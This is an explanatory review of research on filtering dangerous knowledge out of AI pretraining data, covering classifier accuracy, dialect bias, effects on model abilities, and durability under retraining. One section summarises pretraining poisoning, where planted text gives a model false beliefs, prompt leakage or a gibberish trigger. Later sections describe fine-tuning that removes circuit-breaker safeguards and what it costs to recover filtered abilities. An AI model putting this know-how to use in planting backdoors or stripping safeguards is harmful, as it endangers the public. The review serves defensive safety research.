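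On a test set of about 30,000 documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. These figures do not carry over directly to the web. More than a third of the test documents were harmful, far more than in a normal corpus, which raised precision. However, many of the harmless ones were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, which lowered it. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training text because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. If the classifier's labels at a threshold of 0.5 are roughly right, precision on that text was about 11%.

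O'Brien and colleagues read samples of the text their two-stage filter removed. These included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The classifier was trained only on English text, which may explain mistakes on translations. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They deliberately removed too much, and the filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

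### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring a document:

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples |
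| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules on what is harmful |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | How much better a model trained on harmful text predicts the document than an ordinary model does |
| Holdout loss, prompted | The same comparison, using a model shown harmful examples in its prompt |
| fastText | Learned weights for short word sequences |
| Named entities | The density of names from a list of sensitive terms |

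Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless text by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a "helpful-only" version of the same model produced the harmful text by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not compute an F1 score for the list of named entities, which covers only some kinds of harm.

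Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small fine-tuned classifier because running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all of it was too expensive. They then tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, and tried flagging documents by named entities as well. To compare the three filters, they trained models on the filtered text and tested the models' knowledge.

Filtering with the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced the models' scores on WMDP. When the prompted classifier was added as a second step, filtering slightly raised those scores instead. Using named entities brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing them. Chen and colleagues therefore used only the fine-tuned classifier.

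They suggest that real web documents differed from the generated ones on which the prompted classifier had scored well. They also suspect that harm is too subtle to define fully in a prompt, while a fine-tuned model can learn the distinctions from examples. Either way, a difference of 0.02 in F1 on generated text did not predict which filter would work better on a real corpus. A second step also tends to restore some documents, which in this case may have included many of those that mattered.

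Chen and colleagues also checked samples of flagged documents and found that these contained the kind of information the team wanted to remove. This suggests good precision but does not measure recall, because the samples excluded any harmful documents the classifier missed. Measuring recall would mean searching the unflagged text, where harmful documents are so rare that people would have to read a very large sample to find a few.

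### Filtering token by token

Both of these filters remove whole documents, so they can discard an otherwise useful page because of one harmful paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead filter individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology.

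Labelling is much harder at the token level, because hardly any existing datasets mark which tokens in a document are medical. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as health and medical information in general or research on a particular drug.

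The researchers applied an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features to the model Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers kept 600 medical ones. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at four standard deviations or more above their average.

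That rule finds isolated words. In the phrase "insert the catheter", it might pick out only "catheter". The researchers therefore also labelled a token as medical if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one medical feature, however weakly. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

Running Gemma and its autoencoder over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. Whether a word such as "virus" refers to medicine or computer security depends on the text before and after it. Their classifier therefore combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. The final version, built on models with 224 million parameters, reached a test F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on the larger ModernBERT-Large. A version for whole documents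 reached 0.941, but this is not directly comparable with 0.894 because the two scores come from different labels.

Once the classifier has flagged a token, there are two ways to filter it. Loss masking leaves the token in the text as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Token removal replaces the token with a placeholder, which the model isn't trained to predict either. Loss masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about medicine from the flagged tokens in the context. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

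Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering preserved more ability in biology. Even their best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of wrong labels, they flipped more of the classifier's labels at random. Filtering quickly became much less effective, although further errors mattered less once there were many.

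A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if developers lower the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This approach works only with enough computation, and in Rathi and Radford's tests the more aggressive filters also made models worse in all areas.

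Some dangerous subjects may have no suitable autoencoder features, so Rathi and Radford tried labelling whole sentences or documents and giving every token in them the same label. Token classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse filters. In another test, they used a small model to label training data for a larger one. The larger token classifiers outperformed the small ones that had labelled their data, but the larger document classifiers did worse than the small ones.

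All of these classifiers look for text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford point out that some passages may improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a filter like theirs would miss them. The same would apply to a filter for weapons biology.

### Whose writing filters remove

Toxicity filters make many of their mistakes on text by or about minorities. Bender and colleagues worried about C4's word list because it suppresses writing by LGBTQ people. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the list also disproportionately removed text in African American English and non-pornographic writing by sex educators. Xu and colleagues raised a similar concern that year in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Rathi and Radford cite Welbl and colleagues (2021) among those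 who have warned that good labels for filtering are hard to obtain.

A later study supports the finding about dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to find documents in C4 written in African American Language, the term they prefer. The word list reduced the number of these documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, and the total number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million. It was therefore nearly five times as likely to remove a document classified as African American Language as it was to remove the average document.

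However, the classifier was often wrong. Native speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents it had rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, and in 23% of those it had rated at least 90% likely. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names. Some of the documents the word list removed were probably spam, so the 37% figure does not precisely measure how much genuine writing was lost.

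Quality filters can have the same bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters and found that most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than in African American Language. Among the corpora they examined, the share of documents in African American Language was lowest in FineWeb-Edu (0.0009%), which uses a strict educational filter, and highest in RedPajama-v2 (0.18%), which has relatively little filtering.

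Keeping more African American Language text could still represent its speakers poorly. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to produce and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. The annotators agreed little on which texts these were, which suggests that even people from the community would struggle to write a filtering rule that satisfied everyone.

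*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) audited four filters on sentences from Common Crawl: C4's word list, a list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged a smaller share of sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%), because it contains no terms specific to transgender people.

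Among sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter in the audit flagged, the C4 list flagged 99.3%, Dolma's classifier 8.1% and HateBERT only 0.4%. The choice of filter therefore greatly affects which groups' text is removed. These rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so the C4 list does not necessarily remove nearly all text about Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge whether removing each of 500 sentences would do more harm than keeping it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One of these praised the characters in a story, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share could be different for all flagged text. The panel was also very small, although the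 two students agreed on 85% of their judgements.

### What filters miss

Filters can also miss kinds of harmful text they weren't built to find. Stranisci and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged and ran them through three guardrails, which are models that check an assistant's inputs and outputs for harm. The guardrails each classified some of the sentences as unsafe, with counts ranging from 3,921 to 10,800. More than two-thirds of those flagged by Meta's Llama Guard were flagged for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters covers. The guardrails make mistakes too, so these counts only roughly indicate what the filters missed.

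Anyone can publish text that a crawler may collect, so sourcing data from the open web also carries a risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change how a future model behaves. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of planted text survive post-training. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

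When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of the four kinds of attack measurably changed the finished chatbots. The effects included false beliefs and a tendency to reveal private prompts. The fourth attack, an attempt to get around safety training, did not clearly work. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish under conditions the attacker has chosen, still had an effect at 0.001%, or about a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion.

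Safety filters are unlikely to offer much protection against data poisoning. They screen for hate speech, sexual content or weapons knowledge, and a planted document need not contain any of these. Ordinary testing of the finished model may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to produce gibberish under chosen conditions otherwise wrote as fluently as unpoisoned ones. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing sources carefully, but would have to give up some of the breadth that makes web text attractive.

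### Filtering more than once

The filters described so far make one pass over the corpus before training. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Robin Young proposes repeating the process. A developer would train a model on the corpus, have it score every document against written rules, remove the worst and train a new model on what remains. The new model would then score the corpus again. The paper includes some mathematics but no experiments.

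If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then after n rounds the share left is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Young does not expect p to stay constant, since later rounds face subtler material. But if the first round caught 80% of harmful text and the second caught half of the rest, two rounds would still remove 90%. However, a second round only helps if the new model detects harmful text that the first one missed. A model with the same blind spots would give the same documents the same scores and remove nothing new.

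Young also argues that the loss of useful text is limited by how many documents are both harmful and useful. The proof covers only the harmful documents that the filter removes, not the harmless ones it removes by mistake. In the invented example above, harmless documents made up 97% of everything removed, and each further round would remove more of them.

Young proves that the process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. The final model would then approve every document it was trained on. Young acknowledges that badly written rules would still produce a flawed corpus. Documents that look harmless individually might also cause harm in combination. However, people could check the final corpus by reading a sample, which is easier than working out what a model has learned by examining its parameters.

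Researchers have tried a similar loop for quality. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), a vision-language model repeatedly selected its next batch of training data and outperformed a model trained without filtering. The selected data was about as good as data chosen by a strong existing model. In safety filtering, as Young also suggests, a model that has seen less harmful text may become worse at recognising it, which may cause later rounds to stall or start removing the wrong documents.

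## What removal does to dangerous knowledge and to other abilities

A filter's error rate measures how well it sorts documents, but developers also need to know what a model trained on the remaining text can do. Experiments consistently show that filtering can weaken a model's abilities in the targeted subject, though the size of the effect varies widely. Performance usually drops somewhat in closely related subjects too, but seems to change little in distant ones.

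### How researchers measure the trade-off

Researchers choose a target domain of knowledge to remove and several retained domains to keep. They train matched models on filtered and unfiltered text and test both on every domain. At least one retained domain is usually closely related to the target, such as biology for a filter aimed at medicine, because most mistaken removals happen there.

One filtered model shows the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping other abilities at only one threshold. Researchers therefore train models at several thresholds and plot a curve for each filter, with ability in the target domain against ability in a retained one. With the better filter, models keep more ability in the retained domain for the same drop in the target domain. Without these curves, a filter can seem less harmful to other abilities only because it removed less.

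Testing directly for weapons knowledge would require dangerous questions and answers, so researchers mostly rely on proxy benchmarks such as WMDP. Subject experts wrote its biology section, WMDP-Bio, which covers six topics, including dual-use virology, reverse genetics and research on viral vectors. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

A low score suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model would be little help with a weapon. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and neither is the same as guiding someone through laboratory work. Rathi and Radford complain that existing tests either require abilities that appear only in large models or measure knowledge more than capability.

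### Anthropic's one-third cut

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models at several thresholds of their fine-tuned classifier. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair received the same number of documents. On multiple-choice tests, they scored each filtered model by how much of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing it kept:

score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

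A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model is guessing. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the score was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced the model's margin by 33%. The drop was 2.9 percentage points, or about three questions in every hundred.

The unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, since it scored only 8.7 points above guessing, while the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 25 points above guessing on WMDP-Bio. With such a small margin, small errors greatly affect the estimated reduction. Chen and colleagues give an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy, so the reduction could be anything from 25% to 41% at the extremes of those ranges. The threshold was also one of several they tried, and picking a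 good result from several noisy ones tends to make a filter look more effective than it is. They describe the model's size only as "medium".

For retained domains, they tested MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, prose and code. At the 0.939 threshold, none of these dropped significantly. For prose and code they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is undecided between at each step, and calculated

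score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

If perplexity rose from 10 to 10.5, for example, the score would be 0.95.

Filtering did not appear to hurt four of the five retained domains at any threshold. The mathematics results were noisier, with scores rising at some thresholds and falling at others. There is no obvious reason why removing weapons text would affect mathematics, so these swings are probably due to chance, and the test could miss a real loss of about that size. When Chen and colleagues compared filters, they found that overly aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology most.

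Drawing on a larger pool keeps the comparison fair, but the experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing harmful text, not of having less text. A developer who has already used all the suitable text available would have nothing to replace it with. The additional effect of having less text should be small if the filter removes only a small percentage of documents.

### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

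Rathi and Radford tested filtering out medical content across a much wider range of model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They counted diagnosis, treatment, drugs, virology and immunology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or health policy. They based this definition largely on the topics in the medical exams they planned to use, which made it easier for the filter to lower scores on those exams.

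The researchers trained each model on an amount of FineWeb-Edu text suited to its size. They then measured loss on medical papers, biology papers (the nearest retained domain), and papers in fields such as physics and philosophy.

Token filtering damaged the model's biology ability less than document filtering did for the same rise in medical loss, because medical text is spread thinly across the corpus. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in these were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

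Loss may overstate the effect of token filtering, because the method changes which tokens the model learns to predict. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models exams and open questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores did not fall in non-scientific subjects or in sciences other than biology and medicine, but token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

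The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the models' open-ended answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers less likely, by a factor the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model cited contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, while a model trained with loss masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant a low temperature.

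These models gave fluent false answers instead of indicating that they lacked the knowledge, which could harm someone who relies on them for medical advice. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject is less useful to an attacker, but it can still be unsafe for ordinary users who ask about that subject.

In tests on models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training rather than at the start. Developers therefore can't save much effort by cleaning only the text used late in pretraining.

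### What a compute slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown. To calculate it, they first plot how the medical loss of unfiltered models falls as training compute rises. They then take a filtered model, trained with compute C_filtered, and find the point on the curve where an unfiltered model has the same medical loss. If that point is at compute C_unfiltered, then

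slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

For the largest models tested, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same medical ability with about a thirtieth of the compute. Token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000.

These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. Training a model with M parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × M × 20M = 120M² FLOP. Compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller.

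| Filter | Slowdown for a model with 1.8 billion parameters | Size of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | About 30 | About 330 million parameters |
| Token removal | About 7,000 | About 22 million parameters |

The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably extrapolated beyond the measured range. The smallest unfiltered model in the main series had 61 million parameters, and a slowdown of about 900-fold would already put the largest token-filtered model level with it. The exact figure is uncertain, but the result still implies that a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text worse than an unfiltered model about 30 times smaller.

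### Why the effect grows with model size

Filtering caused a larger slowdown in larger models. As models trained on unfiltered data get larger, they train on more medical text and can retain more of it. Models trained on filtered data have only the medical text that the filter missed and what they can infer from other subjects, so their medical loss falls more slowly as they grow.

Suppose that loss in the target domain is a × C^(−α) for unfiltered models and b × C^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is compute and β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

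slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the slowdown rises with compute. If β were half of α, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

Protein models show a similar pattern. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained with and without viral proteins. The models have 8 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. The paper measures how well each model's ranking of mutations by effect correlates with laboratory measurements.

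On viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found a growing effect in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

However, larger filtered models can still know more than smaller ones, even as the slowdown grows. The filtered protein models kept improving on viral proteins as they got larger, only more slowly. The slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model trained with equal compute, whereas the danger depends on what the filtered model can do in absolute terms.

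The difference could matter a great deal for very large models. Suppose a developer filtered the training data for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of the largest known pretraining runs, and the slowdown were 7,000-fold. In the target domain, the model would match an unfiltered one trained with about 7 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than twice the compute O'Brien and colleagues used for a model that scored 50% on WMDP-Bio. If the slowdown kept growing with scale, it would be well above 7,000-fold at that size and the model would be weaker, but this extrapolates very far from models with 1.8 billion parameters.

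Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses, or from material it reads while answering a question. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### What multiple-choice tests can hide

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. For instance, if the correct answers tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than the wrong ones, a model can score above the 25% expected from guessing by picking the longest option. Removing biology text from the training data would not prevent this.

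Shortcuts like this make Anthropic's figure harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that a model could score 30% on WMDP using shortcuts alone. Knowledge would then account for only 3.7 points of the unfiltered model's 33.7%, and filtering would have removed 2.9 of those points, or 78%. The same accuracies could therefore reflect a one-third loss of knowledge or a much larger one, depending on what a model with no knowledge would score.

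To limit the problem, O'Brien and colleagues prepared a subset of WMDP-Bio questions that is more robust to shortcuts, and another in cloze form. A cloze test leaves the list of options out of the prompt. Researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. Rathi and Radford also ran a cloze version of their exams and found the same pattern as in the ordinary version.

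Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to retained domains. On a test with n questions, a model that answers a share p of them correctly has a sampling error of roughly

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

On a 400-question test with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A real loss of 2.9 points, the size of the drop Chen and colleagues report on WMDP, could easily be mistaken for chance variation on such a test. A finding of "no significant drop" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

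A more convincing approach is to set a limit on acceptable harm and test whether the harm falls below it. The protein study did this with 3,000 non-viral sequences and found that filtering changed loss on them by less than its limit of 0.02 nats. Filtering raised the loss of 650-million-parameter models on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 nats, about 20 times that limit.

Averages can also mislead within the target domain. In the largest protein model, removing viral proteins lowered the mutation score by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral tests. Most of this came from the retrovirus family, where the score fell by 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, it fell by only 0.018, so the average would be of little use to a developer worried mainly about influenza. The study found that filtering generally did more damage in virus families that unfiltered models had learned well, so a small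 drop may partly mean that there was little ability to lose.

### How close a subject must be to suffer

Accuracy measures only whether a model ranks the correct answer first. If its confidence in that answer falls from 60% to 45% but the answer still ranks first, accuracy doesn't change. To detect such changes, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured answer loss in *DETER*, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the text of the correct answer. They chose it because the accuracy of small models can stay close to chance.

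Their study repeats Rathi and Radford's medical set-up with newly trained models. The document filter removed 20% of the corpus. The token filter removed 15% for the smaller models and 20% for the largest. Compared with unfiltered models of the same size, answer loss changed as follows:

| Parameters | Filter | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Document | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
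| 521 million | Token | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | Document | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1.03 billion | Token | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

General knowledge barely changed, but biology clearly got worse. In each row, the rise in biology is between a quarter and just over a third of the rise in medicine. This damage is more noticeable than accuracy alone would suggest, though some of it is probably unavoidable because medicine and biology overlap so much.

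The figures also qualify the case for token filtering, which roughly doubled both the effect on medicine and the damage to biology compared with document filtering. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods at equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to match the token filter's effect on medicine might have damaged biology more than the token filter did, but Glarou and Jaggi did not test one.

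The effect of document filtering on medical answer loss also did not grow with model size in their study. It was +1.39 at 113 million parameters and +1.27 at 1.03 billion. The compute slowdown could still have grown, because larger models need far more compute for each further reduction in loss. Anyone who says that filtering becomes more effective with scale should therefore specify the measure.

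The replacement text also affects what a model learns about neighbouring subjects. For one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced text removed from the final stage of training with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. If a developer used the same filter but replaced the removed text with random web pages, the model would probably lose more biology knowledge.

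### Other subjects

Medicine is a fairly easy target for filtering because it is a broad field with its own vocabulary. A filter for weapons biology has to separate a much narrower set of topics from the ordinary biology around them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering seems to work better than filtering out niche scientific topics. If so, results on medicine may overstate what a narrow weapons filter can achieve.

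Filtering has not always worked, even in broader areas. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, a large open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's size or details of the filter could explain why this result differs from the more encouraging ones. It is hard to tell which, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much compute they spent on filtering.

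Anthropic's target includes chemistry, but Chen and colleagues give a single score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can't tell from that score whether a filter did well on one of these and badly on another. The paper's test of what the model retains also combines chemistry with biology.

Cyber security may be harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A description of a software flaw helps one person exploit it and another repair it, and both benefit from understanding ordinary code. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. The results on medicine offer little guidance here, because biology was a related field that researchers wanted to keep and could test separately, whereas a single paragraph on cyber security often contains both knowledge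 to keep and knowledge to remove.

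## How long removed knowledge stays out

Filtering limits what a model knows when its developer finishes training it, but anyone with the model's parameters can train it further. Durability is the amount of further training needed to restore an ability that the developer removed or never let the model learn.

How long removed knowledge stays out matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this, because users run the model on their own machines, can delete any screening software that came with it, and can pass on copies that nobody can recall. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models lag six to twelve months behind closed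 ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open one.

O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo safeguards added after pretraining. (A step is one update of the model's parameters, made after it processes a batch of text.) Filtering might last longer, because an attacker has to train new knowledge into the model instead of uncovering knowledge already there.

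Durability tests can also help developers who keep their weights private. If heavy retraining fails to bring out an ability, this is good evidence that the ability is absent rather than hidden.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with longer retraining runs than any they found in earlier work on language models of at least a billion parameters. They used their matched models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on all the data, one on data passed through a "strong" filter that relied on the keyword list throughout, and one on data passed through a "weak" filter that added the classifier for the final stage of training.

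They compared these models with copies of the unfiltered model that had one of two post-training safeguards. The first, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to provoke harmful answers and train the model not to give them.

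A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used their two restricted sets of questions. For the multiple-choice set, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The cloze set had 1,076 questions.

Before any retraining, the filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze questions. On the multiple-choice questions they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking lowered scores much on general tests, which covered common sense, reading and 53 MMLU subjects far from the filtered text.

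The researchers then trained each model on scientific papers about the proxy topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with post-training safeguards. They were also the most resistant to other kinds of tampering, with one exception. When the researchers manipulated internal activity directly, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their cloze scores did not. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the models had become better at guessing from the options rather than recovered any biology knowledge.

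Retraining can undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about the proxy topics than before. Businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and doing this to a circuit-broken model could remove its protection.

### What the resistance is worth

Ten thousand steps was the length of the test, so the result does not show how much longer the filtered models would have held out. It is also a small amount of training. As a share of pretraining, 305 million tokens is

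305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. In a later paper on protein models, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one full retraining run of this kind takes about ten hours on a single H200, a high-end AI chip. At $5 an hour, that costs about $50.

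O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be a larger obstacle than computing. They point out that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If so, the text would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

This comparison is rough. The $200,000 also paid experts to write exam questions, which an attacker does not need, and the retraining text consisted of existing scientific papers. But WMDP covers fairly harmless knowledge by design, and truly dangerous text may be much harder to find or write. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

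They also caution that they studied models of only one size, without instruction training, and measured knowledge only through questions with fixed answers. A test like theirs shows only that the attacks they tried did not work, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

### When the information is in front of the model

A model that wasn't trained on a subject can still read about it in a prompt. To measure the effect of this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. The model sees only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and also sees the abstract in the open-book version.

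Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but not the ability to find an answer in a passage, so it is less useful for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right page with a search tool needs the model less. That is true for a single fact, but a model might still help someone understand or combine material from many pages, which their test did not measure.

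Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the abstract contained the answer. Models with this safeguard often still failed to answer, because it disrupts how they process text on the subject, whatever its source. Combining the two methods therefore protects against more kinds of attack than either does alone. The combined models also held up better when the prompt included worked examples and when researchers manipulated the models' internal activity, and they did about as well on other tests. Further training on deliberately false documents had no clear added benefit.

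No combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood retraining followed by an open-book test. The retraining disabled the circuit breaking, and the passage provided in the test then supplied the knowledge that filtering had left out.

The open-book result has a benefit for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter dangerous biology out of the training text, then connect the model to a database on the subject only for approved researchers.

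### Protein models and an 80-dollar bill

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reached a less encouraging conclusion in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Developers of protein models usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for others to retrain easily.

The researchers trained every model on about 315 billion tokens. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, 0.11%. Widening the filter had diminishing returns. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it raised loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

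Besides loss and mutation prediction, the researchers tested how well the models could predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Here too, filtering mainly affected viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered precision on them by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. The largest model's precision on other proteins rose slightly.

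The researchers then trained the filtered models on viral sequences that the filter had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. They report the compute used in exaFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP) and assume an H100 chip costs $4 an hour, which works out at about $3.30 per exaFLOP. The language-modelling figures below are for proteins from unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, where recovery took longest at 650 million parameters.

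| Parameters | Cost to recover language modelling | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | About $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, since it rises with size. The last step in the table is weak evidence for this. A model with 3 billion parameters uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as one with 650 million, which alone would raise the cost of language modelling from about $15 to about $60. The $60 figure is well within the measured range, so the larger model may not have needed more data to recover.

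After the researchers trained both models on laboratory measurements of mutations, the recovered 3-billion-parameter model matched an unfiltered one, so the recovery was not superficial. Retraining slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but at 650 million parameters this decline was less than a tenth of the improvement for viral proteins.

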